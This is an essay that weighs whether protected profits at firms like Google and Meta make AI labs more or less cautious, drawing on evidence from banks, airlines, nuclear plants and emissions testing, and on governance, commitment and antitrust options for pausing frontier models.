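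### How did the leaders answer the call to slow down?

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted governments and industry in democratic countries to control the pace together, and the United States to seek cooperation with China.

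Altman joined the call, saying that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for their most capable systems. OpenAI later agreed to what Zvi described in *AI #197* as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Zuckerberg doubted that the industry needed to slow down. Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined it, and Google is planning a standards body for frontier AI with OpenAI and Anthropic.

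Hassabis's answer is much closer to Amodei's than to Zuckerberg's, so the answers don't split between rich companies and standalone labs. The men differ most obviously in what they believe about AI. Hassabis has worried about AGI since before Google bought DeepMind, while Zuckerberg is more afraid of a few people controlling a powerful system.

The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all expressed support for a possible pause earlier in the year, but only on the condition that other companies paused too. None of them had decided what would trigger a pause or what would end it.

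In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He now wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new, more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period he thinks the law should require. The difference gives some idea of how cautious he believes one lab can be while its rivals carry on.

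OpenAI makes the same complaint. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI considers its own pauses costly and thinks a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Both companies have an interest in rules that would also bind their rivals. But if they are right, the most important loss is competitive position, and a rich parent company can make up for only part of it.

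### What else separates these labs?

The founders' beliefs are probably the strongest rival explanation. Amodei writes that he and his colleagues started Anthropic to make the whole industry safer by example. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. So caution helps Anthropic recruit, which may offset part of what looks like sacrifice. OpenAI and DeepMind also began with people who worried about powerful AI. Meta's AI division did not, and it has the lowest grade of the four. A ranking by founding mission would fit the index about as well as a ranking by ownership.

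Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds, "At other times, it doesn't." The February revision of its pause commitment is a good example of a time it didn't. Anthropic had the same founders before and after that revision.

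The most advanced lab also has more to hold back, because a company can't delay a model with dangerous cyber abilities until it has one. Meta had no frontier model until October 2026, so for most of the year it had little opportunity to show this kind of restraint. A lab that has fallen behind may also hurry to catch up, however rich its parent is. Google's four releases in about five weeks look like an example, although they would also fit a company defending its search business. Those new models make Google a fairer comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI from now on, because it now has something worth delaying.

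OpenAI and Anthropic are less "standalone" than they used to be. Large companies hold stakes in them, so cloud and search profits helped pay for the laboratories that then paused. A defender of the slack claim could say that both sides of the comparison therefore have rich parents' money. But some of that money came with revenue and computing targets, which give the laboratories a reason not to pause. If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks late, Google and Amazon will lose some sales of it through their clouds, and so bear part of the cost of Anthropic's caution.

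## Have protected profits made firms safer in other industries?

Four AI developers are too few to show whether large profits make a company careful. In other industries, economists have compared dozens of banks and airlines, about a hundred nuclear reactors and thousands of garages that test cars. They still disagree about whether profits make banks more careful. Higher profits were associated with fewer accidents at small airlines, but not clearly at large ones. American reactors became no less safe, and perhaps safer, after their owners lost the protection of regulated prices.

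### Banks with something to lose

Economists' most developed argument that protected profits restrain firms is about banks. For decades, American rules limited entry into banking and capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, so an established bank could count on good profits for years. The present value of those future profits is the bank's franchise value, or charter value. A bank that fails loses its licence and all its franchise value.

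Suppose a bank earns $8 million a year from safe loans. At a discount rate of 10 percent, its future profits are worth $80 million today. Riskier loans would add $5 million to this year's expected profit but carry a 10 percent chance of ruining the bank. That chance costs the owners $8 million on average, so they keep to safe loans. If new competitors then cut the yearly profit to $4 million, the bank's future profits are worth only $40 million. The same chance of ruin now costs $4 million, which is less than the $5 million gain, so the owners prefer the risky loans.

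Deposit insurance makes the problem worse. Savers know they will get their money back, so they have little reason to ask what the bank does with it. The bank keeps any profit from its gambles, but the insurer covers much of the loss if they fail. The failures of American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, cost an estimated $180 billion.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why deposit insurance had worked well for most of its fifty years and then run into major problems in the early 1980s. He hypothesised that growing competition had reduced banks' franchise values, which led banks to choose riskier assets and hold less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. An earlier version, Keeley (1988), tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, measuring franchise value by comparing the market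 value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, summarise Keeley's result as a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, lower franchise values and more bank failures in the 1980s.

Hellmann and his co-authors modeled how a regulator should respond to the same problem. The usual remedy is to make banks hold more capital, so that the owners lose more if a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so holding more of it lowers the bank's future profits. This reduces its franchise value and makes gambling more attractive. In the model, capital rules can still make banks prudent, but only by requiring an inefficiently large amount of capital.

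They therefore recommend limiting the interest that banks may pay on deposits as well. Without a limit, a bank can offer slightly more than its careful rivals, attract their customers and gamble with the new deposits. The limit protects every bank's profits and stops any one bank from growing this way. Search gives Google protected profits, but those profits don't stop Google or anyone else from trying to win chatbot users with a rushed product.

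Other economists doubt that protected profits make banks safer. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They also showed that, in theory, less competition can make banks riskier. Banks with little competition can charge more for loans, and borrowers who have to pay high interest have more reason to take risks in the hope of a large return. More loans may then fail, even if the bank wants to be careful. In an early draft of a related paper, *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2005) attribute the mixed evidence partly to measurement, because most studies had a good measure of risk or of competition, but not both.

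A firm can also become more cautious and yet less safe. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which stronger competition lowers banks' profits and brings them closer to failure, so they make safer loans. They still fail more often because they have less profit to absorb losses. Similarly, a standalone lab with little money might avoid large gambles but still be unable to keep its safety work going through a bad year.

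The franchise value argument applies less to Google than to banks, partly because failure ends a bank's future profits. A regulator closes a bank that can't repay its depositors, but Google's search business could survive an accident with Gemini.

The other is that a bank usually keeps its franchise by being prudent, whereas Google's managers feared in December 2022 that waiting might cost them theirs. Let F be the franchise value, f the chance that rushing destroys it, w the chance that waiting destroys it, and G the immediate gain from rushing. Waiting is the better choice if

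(f − w) × F > G

For the bank with the $80 million franchise, w was zero. If waiting carried a 4 percent risk, the left side would fall to $4.8 million, less than the $5 million gain, and the owners would gamble. If waiting is more dangerous to the franchise than rushing, a larger franchise makes the firm hurry more. Keeley's evidence is about banks that took risks because they had less to lose, so it doesn't tell us much about the defence claim, which concerns firms that take risks because they still have a great deal to lose.

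### Are profitable airlines safer?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year (operating income as a share of revenue). Using the previous year's margin matters because a crash can itself reduce profits. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, Alaska's harsh conditions and the improvement in airline safety over time.

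An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's profit margin, a typical amount of variation in Rose's data, went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, and chance would produce a result this strong about one time in 14 if profit had no effect. But the estimated effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the result was only due to some airlines having managers who were good at both making money and preventing accidents.

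She also looked at airlines of different sizes. The table shows what happened when the margin rose by one percentage point, with ranges that come from different versions of her calculations. An incident is a hazard that didn't kill or seriously injure anyone or badly damage an aircraft. The incident figures cover 26 of the airlines.

| Size | Airlines in the full sample | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
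|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| Medium | 14 | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 1.9 to 2.7% fewer |
| Large | 6 | Between 0.7% fewer and 0.2% more | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

The accident figures are too imprecise to prove that an airline's size matters, but the incident figures differ clearly between large and small airlines. Large airlines reported more incidents after profitable years. This may not mean they were less safe, since a careful airline may report problems that a careless one does not. Rose suggests that large airlines could raise money elsewhere when profits were low, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, inspected them more strictly.

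Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon resemble the large airlines much more than the small ones. They can borrow tens of billions of dollars in a quarter, so another good year for advertising probably adds little to their safety work. Rose's results fit a weaker version of the slack claim, that a shortage of money makes a firm less safe but extra money makes little difference once it has plenty. OpenAI and Anthropic would then be at a disadvantage mainly if investors stopped funding them.

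Stronger competition doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous either. The United States largely stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards.

A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university that announced the results. For every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Rose tested for a steady effect of profit, and so would have missed a pattern like this.

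One explanation is that managers, perhaps unconsciously, save on safety when a small saving would let them reach a target. If so, a rich company just short of its target could be under more pressure than a poor one with no hope of reaching its own. Amazon, which has told investors to expect rapid cloud growth, would find it hardest to accept a delay to a popular model in a quarter when it was just short of its target.

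### Nuclear plants without protected prices

For about four decades, regulated utilities owned every American power reactor. Regulators set the utilities' prices, and their return on investment depended little on how well they ran their plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

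Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes improvements that all reactors shared. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also produced more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), a summary for general readers, she explains that plant managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly has no power to sell.

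The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in a *Comment* (2019). Her cautious summary, that safety did not get worse and may have improved, holds even if Lei and Tsai are right. That still counts against the view that protected income makes a firm safer, because the reactors that lost it did no worse than those that kept it.

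AI companies have a similar reason to prevent failures that their customers notice. But emergency shutdowns are fairly common and cost the owner money immediately, and a company can have few of them without being well prepared for a very rare disaster. The reactor studies are therefore better evidence about reliability than about the risk of catastrophe.

### When customers want less safety

Airline passengers want a safe airline, but a driver with a polluting car wants a lenient emissions test, because a strict garage will fail the car and other people will breathe most of the fumes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied how competition affects these tests, using data on 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

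The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could compete for customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and the garage also lost the chance to sell them repairs. The study measured competition by the number of other facilities within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

Each extra rival nearby raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Normally 93 percent of cars passed, so one more rival meant that about one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

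Places with many garages might have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's age, model and mileage. They also looked at facilities run by city governments, universities and utilities, which test only their own vehicles and can't lose customers. Nearby competitors didn't raise pass rates at these facilities. Finally, the researchers used a rule change that made it harder to cheat on cars from model year 2001 or later. Competition raised the pass rate of older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. It's difficult to explain both results unless some garages cheated to keep their customers.

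Each extra rival increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. With no rival nearby, though, new garages were stricter than established ones by almost one percentage point. By these estimates, new garages were the more lenient group only where they had more than four close rivals, and few did. A newcomer isn't always the most reckless firm in a market, although the usual argument about standalone labs assumes that it has the least to lose.

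The study measured competition, not profit, so it can't show whether higher profits would have made garages cheat less. It is relevant to AI when customers want something that endangers other people. Some users prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, including requests for help with hacking, and they can switch to another model in minutes. When customers want a secure system for their own protection, as Hassabis says businesses do, competition should make systems safer.

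Competition doesn't have to produce misconduct. In a theoretical paper, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to it if the firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. The largest AI developers don't fit this description very well, because there are few of them and they are all trying to build a model that can do almost everything.

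### Could anyone measure this in AI?

The airlines Rose studied had about 980 accidents over thirty years, and even with that many she could only just detect an effect of profit. AI companies have disclosed far fewer serious accidents, and the catastrophe that worries people most has not happened. If search profits reduced the danger from Google's models by 7 percent, there would be too few accidents on record to detect it.

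Airlines also had to report accidents to investigators who used a single definition. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety and penalise neglect. Banks and reactors have inspectors who know roughly what to look for. Governments have only begun to regulate frontier AI, and researchers still argue about how to test whether a model is dangerous. A rich AI company therefore has more freedom than a rich airline to decide what counts as safe enough.

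An airline that maintains its aircraft well protects its passengers even if its competitors are careless, but a careful AI developer may not be able to protect anyone from a careless rival's model. The airlines in Rose's sample also didn't have to fear that a rival would soon make flying obsolete. The banks come closest to Google's position, because other financial companies were taking over some of their services, and Keeley presents evidence that large banks became riskier as their protection weakened.

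### What happens to money from another division?

A safety team at Google DeepMind brings in no revenue, so Alphabet's headquarters has to pay for it with money from elsewhere in the company. Economists call this movement of cash between divisions an internal capital market.

Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to study whether a company's cash flow in one business affects its investment in another. Oil companies suddenly had much less cash, and some also owned businesses outside the oil industry. Cheaper oil gave a company that owned a chain of shops, for example, no reason to open fewer of them. But Lamont found that the companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses significantly, compared with what was typical in those industries. Most of the cuts fell on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

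A safety team's budget may shrink when advertising profits fall, even though the team's work is no less useful.

Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, rejected Lamont's explanation. He found that most of these oil companies had plenty of cash and few behaved as if they were short of it, and he concluded that oil income had no significant effect on investment in their other businesses. By his reasoning, a company as rich as Alphabet could easily protect its safety budget through a bad year if it wanted to.

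It is less certain that Google would want to keep funding safety work if its search income fell sharply. The 1986 fall in the oil price had little to do with the prospects of an oil company's shops, but such a fall in search income would probably come from a rival's AI, and Google's executives would then want better models sooner. They might move safety researchers and their chips to the next model even if the company had enough cash for both, so funding for safety work would be least secure when the rush made that work most necessary.

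Economists disagree about how well headquarters uses the cash it controls. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on expanding the company when they should return it to shareholders. The oil industry was one of his main examples. He thought debt helped, because managers have to pay interest and can't spend that money on projects they favour.

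Stein (1997) was more optimistic in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. Headquarters, unlike a bank, has the authority to take money from one project and give it to a more promising one. His model implies that this may work best when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects.

Neither argument is very encouraging for safety. Suppose that $100 million spent on a new product would return $130 million, while the same amount spent on safety would return $105 million and prevent $500 million of harm to other people. A headquarters that picks winners for its shareholders will choose the product. Jensen's wasteful managers might choose safety, since they have some freedom to ignore shareholders. DeepMind benefited from that kind of freedom when it gave away AlphaFold's results, but it also allowed Mark Zuckerberg to gamble huge sums on data centres.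 Jensen's argument implies that managers will have less of this freedom as the companies borrow more to build data centres.

Headquarters may also give division managers larger investment budgets to win their cooperation. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, by Scharfstein and Stein, models this process. Managers lobby for resources, and stronger divisions tend to end up subsidizing weaker ones. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* reports a similar pattern in 165 diversified companies in 1979. Divisions in industries with good prospects invested less than independent firms in the same industries, and divisions in industries with poor prospects invested more. The pattern was strongest in small divisions.

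This could help a safety team, which is small and earns nothing, but only if someone with influence argues for it. The pattern was also stronger in companies whose managers owned few of the shares. Founders who own a large share of the company should be less willing to support a division that loses money, because much of that money is theirs.

Meta is an exception to that expectation. Zuckerberg owns a large stake in the company, yet he accepts heavy losses on headsets and glasses, presumably because he believes in the products.

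## What could direct these profits towards restraint?

### Who can order a delay?

At Google and Meta, the founders could order a delay even if every other shareholder objected. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 27.4 and 25.3 percent of the votes at Google's parent company in April 2026, which gives them a majority if they vote together. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that Mark Zuckerberg alone held 60.8 percent of its votes.

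They own a much smaller share of the companies than their share of the votes, because they hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg owned 13.4 percent of Meta in October, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Alphabet's ten-vote shares make up 6.9 percent of its stock.

Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, and no founder holds close to a majority of the votes. If Amazon delayed a model and its shares then fell for a year, large investment funds could help vote out its directors. At Alphabet and Meta, unhappy investors can do little except sell, because founders control most of the votes.

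All four boards are legally free to choose caution. American courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith and with reasonable care, and a board could defend delaying an AI system as a way to protect the company from lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Voting control and investors' patience therefore matter more than any legal duty to maximise profit.

Meta's board argues that its share structure lets managers focus on the long term. NorthStar Asset Management, an investor that wants shares to carry equal votes, blames the structure for a series of oversight failures. It also points out that Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025, when investors were alarmed by its AI spending. Zuckerberg could keep spending after that fall because nobody could remove him, and the same protection would let him hold back a model for a year.

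Outside shareholders might not be more careful. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how they voted in June by assuming that all holders of ten-vote shares voted as the board recommended.

| Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without the ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
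| Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Almost all outside shareholders wanted more power, but few of them supported the AI oversight proposal. Some may have thought it unnecessary because Alphabet had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year. None of the proposals asked Alphabet to slow down, so the vote is only weak evidence of what shareholders would do with more power.

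### Meta's non-voting shares

In January 2027 Meta plans to give its shareholders one non-voting Class C share for every share they hold. It can then sell more of these shares to investors, or use them to pay employees and buy companies. Méndez (2026) reports in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* that Meta expects to have to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years. Borrowing on that scale could damage its credit rating.

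Zuckerberg told a special committee of directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting control, according to CNA. He also rejected the committee's proposal to end his extra votes if he died, left the company or gave up much of his stake. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) reports that other shareholders did not vote on the plan, because he could approve it alone.

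Meta could have raised money by selling shares for a long time without threatening Zuckerberg's majority of the votes. At a market value of $1.8 trillion, the figure another shareholder used in the proxy statement, Meta would have had to sell about $860 billion of one-vote shares to reduce him to half the votes. He was also worried about a proposed one-time tax on California billionaires, which could cost him roughly $12 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). He warned that selling shares to pay the tax could leave him with less than 53 percent of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*.

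Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his Class C shares immediately. Limits on the rest lapse over eight years if he continues to lead Meta. After that, he could sell half of his financial stake without losing any votes. He would then lose half as much money if a careless launch ruined the company.

The new shares also weaken a discipline that Michael Jensen thought useful. Lenders can demand interest and shareholders can usually vote, but buyers of Class C shares can do neither.

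### What did investors object to in October?

Founders who can't be outvoted still care about the share price, because a low price means each new share raises less money and employees' stock is worth less.

Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading on 29 October. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributed the fall to disappointing results and to worries about how much cash Amazon was spending on AI. Alphabet's shares had dropped 11 percent after hours the evening before. Meta's had risen 3 percent after its results a week earlier.

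Meta had also spent more cash than it brought in, so that can't have been investors' only objection. Its revenue beat expectations, while Alphabet grew more slowly than analysts had forecast. Amazon's sales were only 0.1 percent below the forecast, but its profit per share was about 4 percent below. Investors seem to tolerate heavy AI spending as long as revenue keeps up with it.

They have also been willing to pay for it. In June Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of stock, then increased the amount to $84.75 billion two days later, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $10 billion of the stock, as Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* reported. Alphabet set aside about $30 billion of the planned sales for taxes on employees' stock awards, so not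 all the money was for data centres.

If investors forced a company to spend less, it would eventually have fewer chips for training, but safety work could suffer too. Suppose a company uses 50 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 45 percent to train models and 5 percent for safety experiments, and then has to give up a tenth of the total. If it keeps all the computing power that serves customers and cuts the other two uses by the same proportion, training and safety work each lose a fifth of theirs. The next model would arrive later, but the company would have less computing power to test it.

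The effect probably also depends on how the company makes money from AI. Meta says its frontier AI investments will take longer to pay off than those in its core business, so investors who wanted cash soon would have reason to press for cuts to the frontier models first. Amazon's quickest way to earn more is to sell more of the computing capacity it has already bought, and new models from OpenAI and Anthropic help it do that. Pressure on Amazon could therefore speed up model releases even while it slowed data centre construction.

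Amazon kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026. Microsoft had lowered its annual plan by less than 3 percent, too little to show an effect on its models.

### Promises that are expensive to break

A cautious founder can change his mind and a cautious chief executive can lose his job, so restraint is more dependable if the company has committed money or time in a way it can't easily reverse.

The simplest commitment is a protected safety budget, fixed for several years, but Alphabet could cancel it if search income fell. An endowment outside the company would be safer. At a return of 4 percent, $25 billion would pay for a safety programme of $1 billion a year indefinitely, and Alphabet sold more debt than that in a single quarter. Researchers paid by the endowment would still need Alphabet's permission to test unreleased models on its chips, so Alphabet would also have to promise them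 access and computing time.

A budget doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, and DeepMind's failed attempt at independence suggests that a parent company won't readily give up that power. But a company could agree to lose money if it broke a promise to wait. For example, Alphabet could hand $15 billion to a trustee and agree to forfeit it if Google released a frontier model before an outside auditor had finished testing it. In the earlier illustration, a three-month delay cost between $1 billion and nearly $12 billion, which is less than Alphabet would forfeit by releasing the model early.

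Alphabet has enough cash to do this, unlike many smaller labs. The promise would still fail if Alphabet's managers came to believe they would lose most of the search business by waiting, because $15 billion would then look like a small price.

A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extreme profits from AI, could make a race safer by making victory less valuable. Polborn's ratio π is higher when firms are more willing to accept danger. It was 2 in the earlier example, where a firm earns 120 if it wins the new market and 40 if a rival does.

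If the winner must give 40 to charity, π falls to 40/40, or 1. If the winner instead pays the loser 20, the winner earns 100 and the loser 60, and π falls to 40/60, or 0.67. Paying the loser reduces the pressure more, even though the payment is half as large, because it also gives the loser more to protect.

A windfall clause would do little about Google's fear for its search business. If it applied to yearly profits above $1 trillion, Alphabet would owe nothing, because it earns far less. Managers worried about losing search users next year would have as much reason to hurry as before. A company might also try to escape the clause once the sums became enormous.

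Outside audits could reduce the secrecy that makes pacing difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and the companies can afford them. Alphabet paid its financial auditor, Ernst & Young, $68.7 million in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Of this, $37.9 million was for the audit itself and the rest was for other services, including tax work. Someone auditing the safety of Google's models might hesitate to criticise a client that could offer so much extra business, so an independent body should choose the auditor. The auditor should also be able to publish a warning, because a report that only the company sees doesn't reassure its rivals.

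### What did the White House Accord promise?

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, NDTV Profit reported. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also said he would name someone to oversee it.

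These measures concern how companies check their own work and don't limit how fast they may train or release models. An auditor might still find a fault that persuades a company to wait. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors who would sit on the board committee, so the committee could hardly hold back a model he was determined to release.

### Can competitors legally agree to pause?

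The leaders of several AI developers have said they would be more willing to slow down if their rivals did too, but American competition law makes it risky for them to sign a contract to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements. They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, automatically.

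An agreement to stop developing a dangerous type of model could count as a restriction of output, which is one of the main things Congress meant antitrust law to prevent. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, and also one of the hardest to defend in court. Companies may not make even an agreement that a court would eventually approve, because they fear the cost of the lawsuit.

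OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. These two steps differ legally. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but to assist the project it would presumably need the other developer's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement that a court could examine.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives competitors some protection when they do research together. Courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying project, and anyone who wins an antitrust lawsuit against it can recover only their actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, as a pause would, so customers who lost $1 billion because of an illegal pause could collect $3 billion.

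Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. In 2015 Congress made a similar exception for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and could write new ones. In the meantime, companies can ask the department for its opinion on a particular plan.

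Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of an agreement to restrain AI when one of the companies involved has a monopoly to protect. If Google and OpenAI had agreed in 2022 to keep chatbots from the public until they stopped inventing facts, the agreement might have spared users some bad advice, but it would also have protected Google's search profits for years. An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only models that could, for example, carry out serious cyberattacks, and if the companies kept competing on price and in everything else they sell.

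Companies can avoid the conspiracy problem by acting alone, as Alphabet would if it made the $15 billion promise. Governments can also avoid it by imposing a delay, such as the waiting period Dario Amodei wants, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone.

### Would weakening Google's monopoly make AI safer?

A court order that weakens a monopoly may make AI more dangerous if the monopoly's profits were funding caution, or safer if they were funding a race to develop it. The remedies in the Google search case give some idea of how both effects might work.

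In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it continue paying other companies to feature its search engine. But he banned exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. One reason he didn't go further was that he thought generative AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for decades. He included Gemini in the ban to prevent Google from extending its dominance of search to AI. Google's appeal could still overturn the ruling.

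The ruling is unlikely to leave Google short of money for safety. If Google Services lost a tenth of its operating income, Alphabet would earn about $16 billion a year less but could still pay for a $1 billion safety programme many times over.

The effect on Google's hurry could be larger, but it is uncertain whether Google would rush more or less. Without exclusive contracts, launching Gemini early does less to keep rivals out, so Google has less reason to rush. In the earlier example, a firm certain to face a rival accepted an accident risk of up to 67 percent if an early launch would keep the rival out, but only 20 percent if it would not. Sharing search data, however, gives Google a new reason to rush, because it helps rivals improve their products and makes the threat to Google's search business more serious.

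### Three views of market power in AI

The AI Now Institute objects to the way large companies use their older businesses to support AI. It argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain from increasing demand for AI because they sell cloud computing, even though it thinks nobody has found a clear way to make AI itself profitable. If computing power stays scarce, these companies control the supply, and if models need less of it, they can serve more customers at a lower cost.

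The Institute's example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a surprisingly cheap model in January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent in a day, but Amazon's and Meta's rose. Smaller cloud companies offer only a limited alternative, because some depend on the large ones for business. If the Institute is right, limiting cross-subsidies would remove some of the money funding the race.

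In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that the market for AI models needs such intervention. They argue that training the world's best model is extremely expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve their models by having them practise in virtual environments. In their view, a little market power can even be useful, because the hope of high profits encourages companies to innovate. They suggest that governments do nothing about market power in AI for now.

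Goldstein and Salib's essay doesn't fully address the Institute's concern, because it covers only the market for models. The Institute worries mainly about companies that also own the cloud, office software or search engine through which people reach those models. Goldstein and Salib note only that this kind of ownership can also increase competition. For instance, Google's own chips compete with Nvidia's.

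If they are right about the market for models, core profits could become more important for restraint. They describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins. A standalone lab in that position couldn't fund a long delay, whereas Google could still rely on its profits from search.

But a leader's pause would then give the world only about six months before cheaper developers caught up. The length of that delay would depend on why they can follow so quickly. If they mostly copy the leader, its pause would slow them too. The AI Now Institute reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of one of OpenAI's. Goldstein and Salib put more weight on steady improvements in training methods, which would continue during a pause.

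*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues against the usual approach of competition policy. It says AI would be easiest to slow if competitors merged or cooperated but no company controlled several stages of production. If only one company worked at each stage, such as making chips, collecting data or training models, none would have a direct competitor to race against. Any company that became worried could also slow the whole industry, because the others could not buy what it supplies from anyone else.

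Amazon's reported part in the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that a supplier can slow an AI developer, though not always for safety reasons. Google is harder for a supplier to slow because it designs its own chips and trains its models in its own data centres.

The best reply to AI Impacts is that a single leader is safe only if it is careful. If Meta were the only company training frontier models, their safety would depend largely on Zuckerberg's judgement, and customers could not switch to a more cautious developer. Suppliers might rarely use their power to slow AI development, since they earn money by selling. Foreign developers could ignore the arrangement. And if Goldstein and Salib are right about how cheaply others can follow, the leader would soon have competitors.

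Making Google separate its AI division from its search and cloud businesses would meet the objections of both the AI Now Institute and AI Impacts. But it might not slow AI down. In Igami's model, the established disk drive manufacturers adopted the new technology faster once he split them up. A separate Google DeepMind would no longer have to defend search, but it would also have no search profits to lose and would need investors or customers to pay for its chips.
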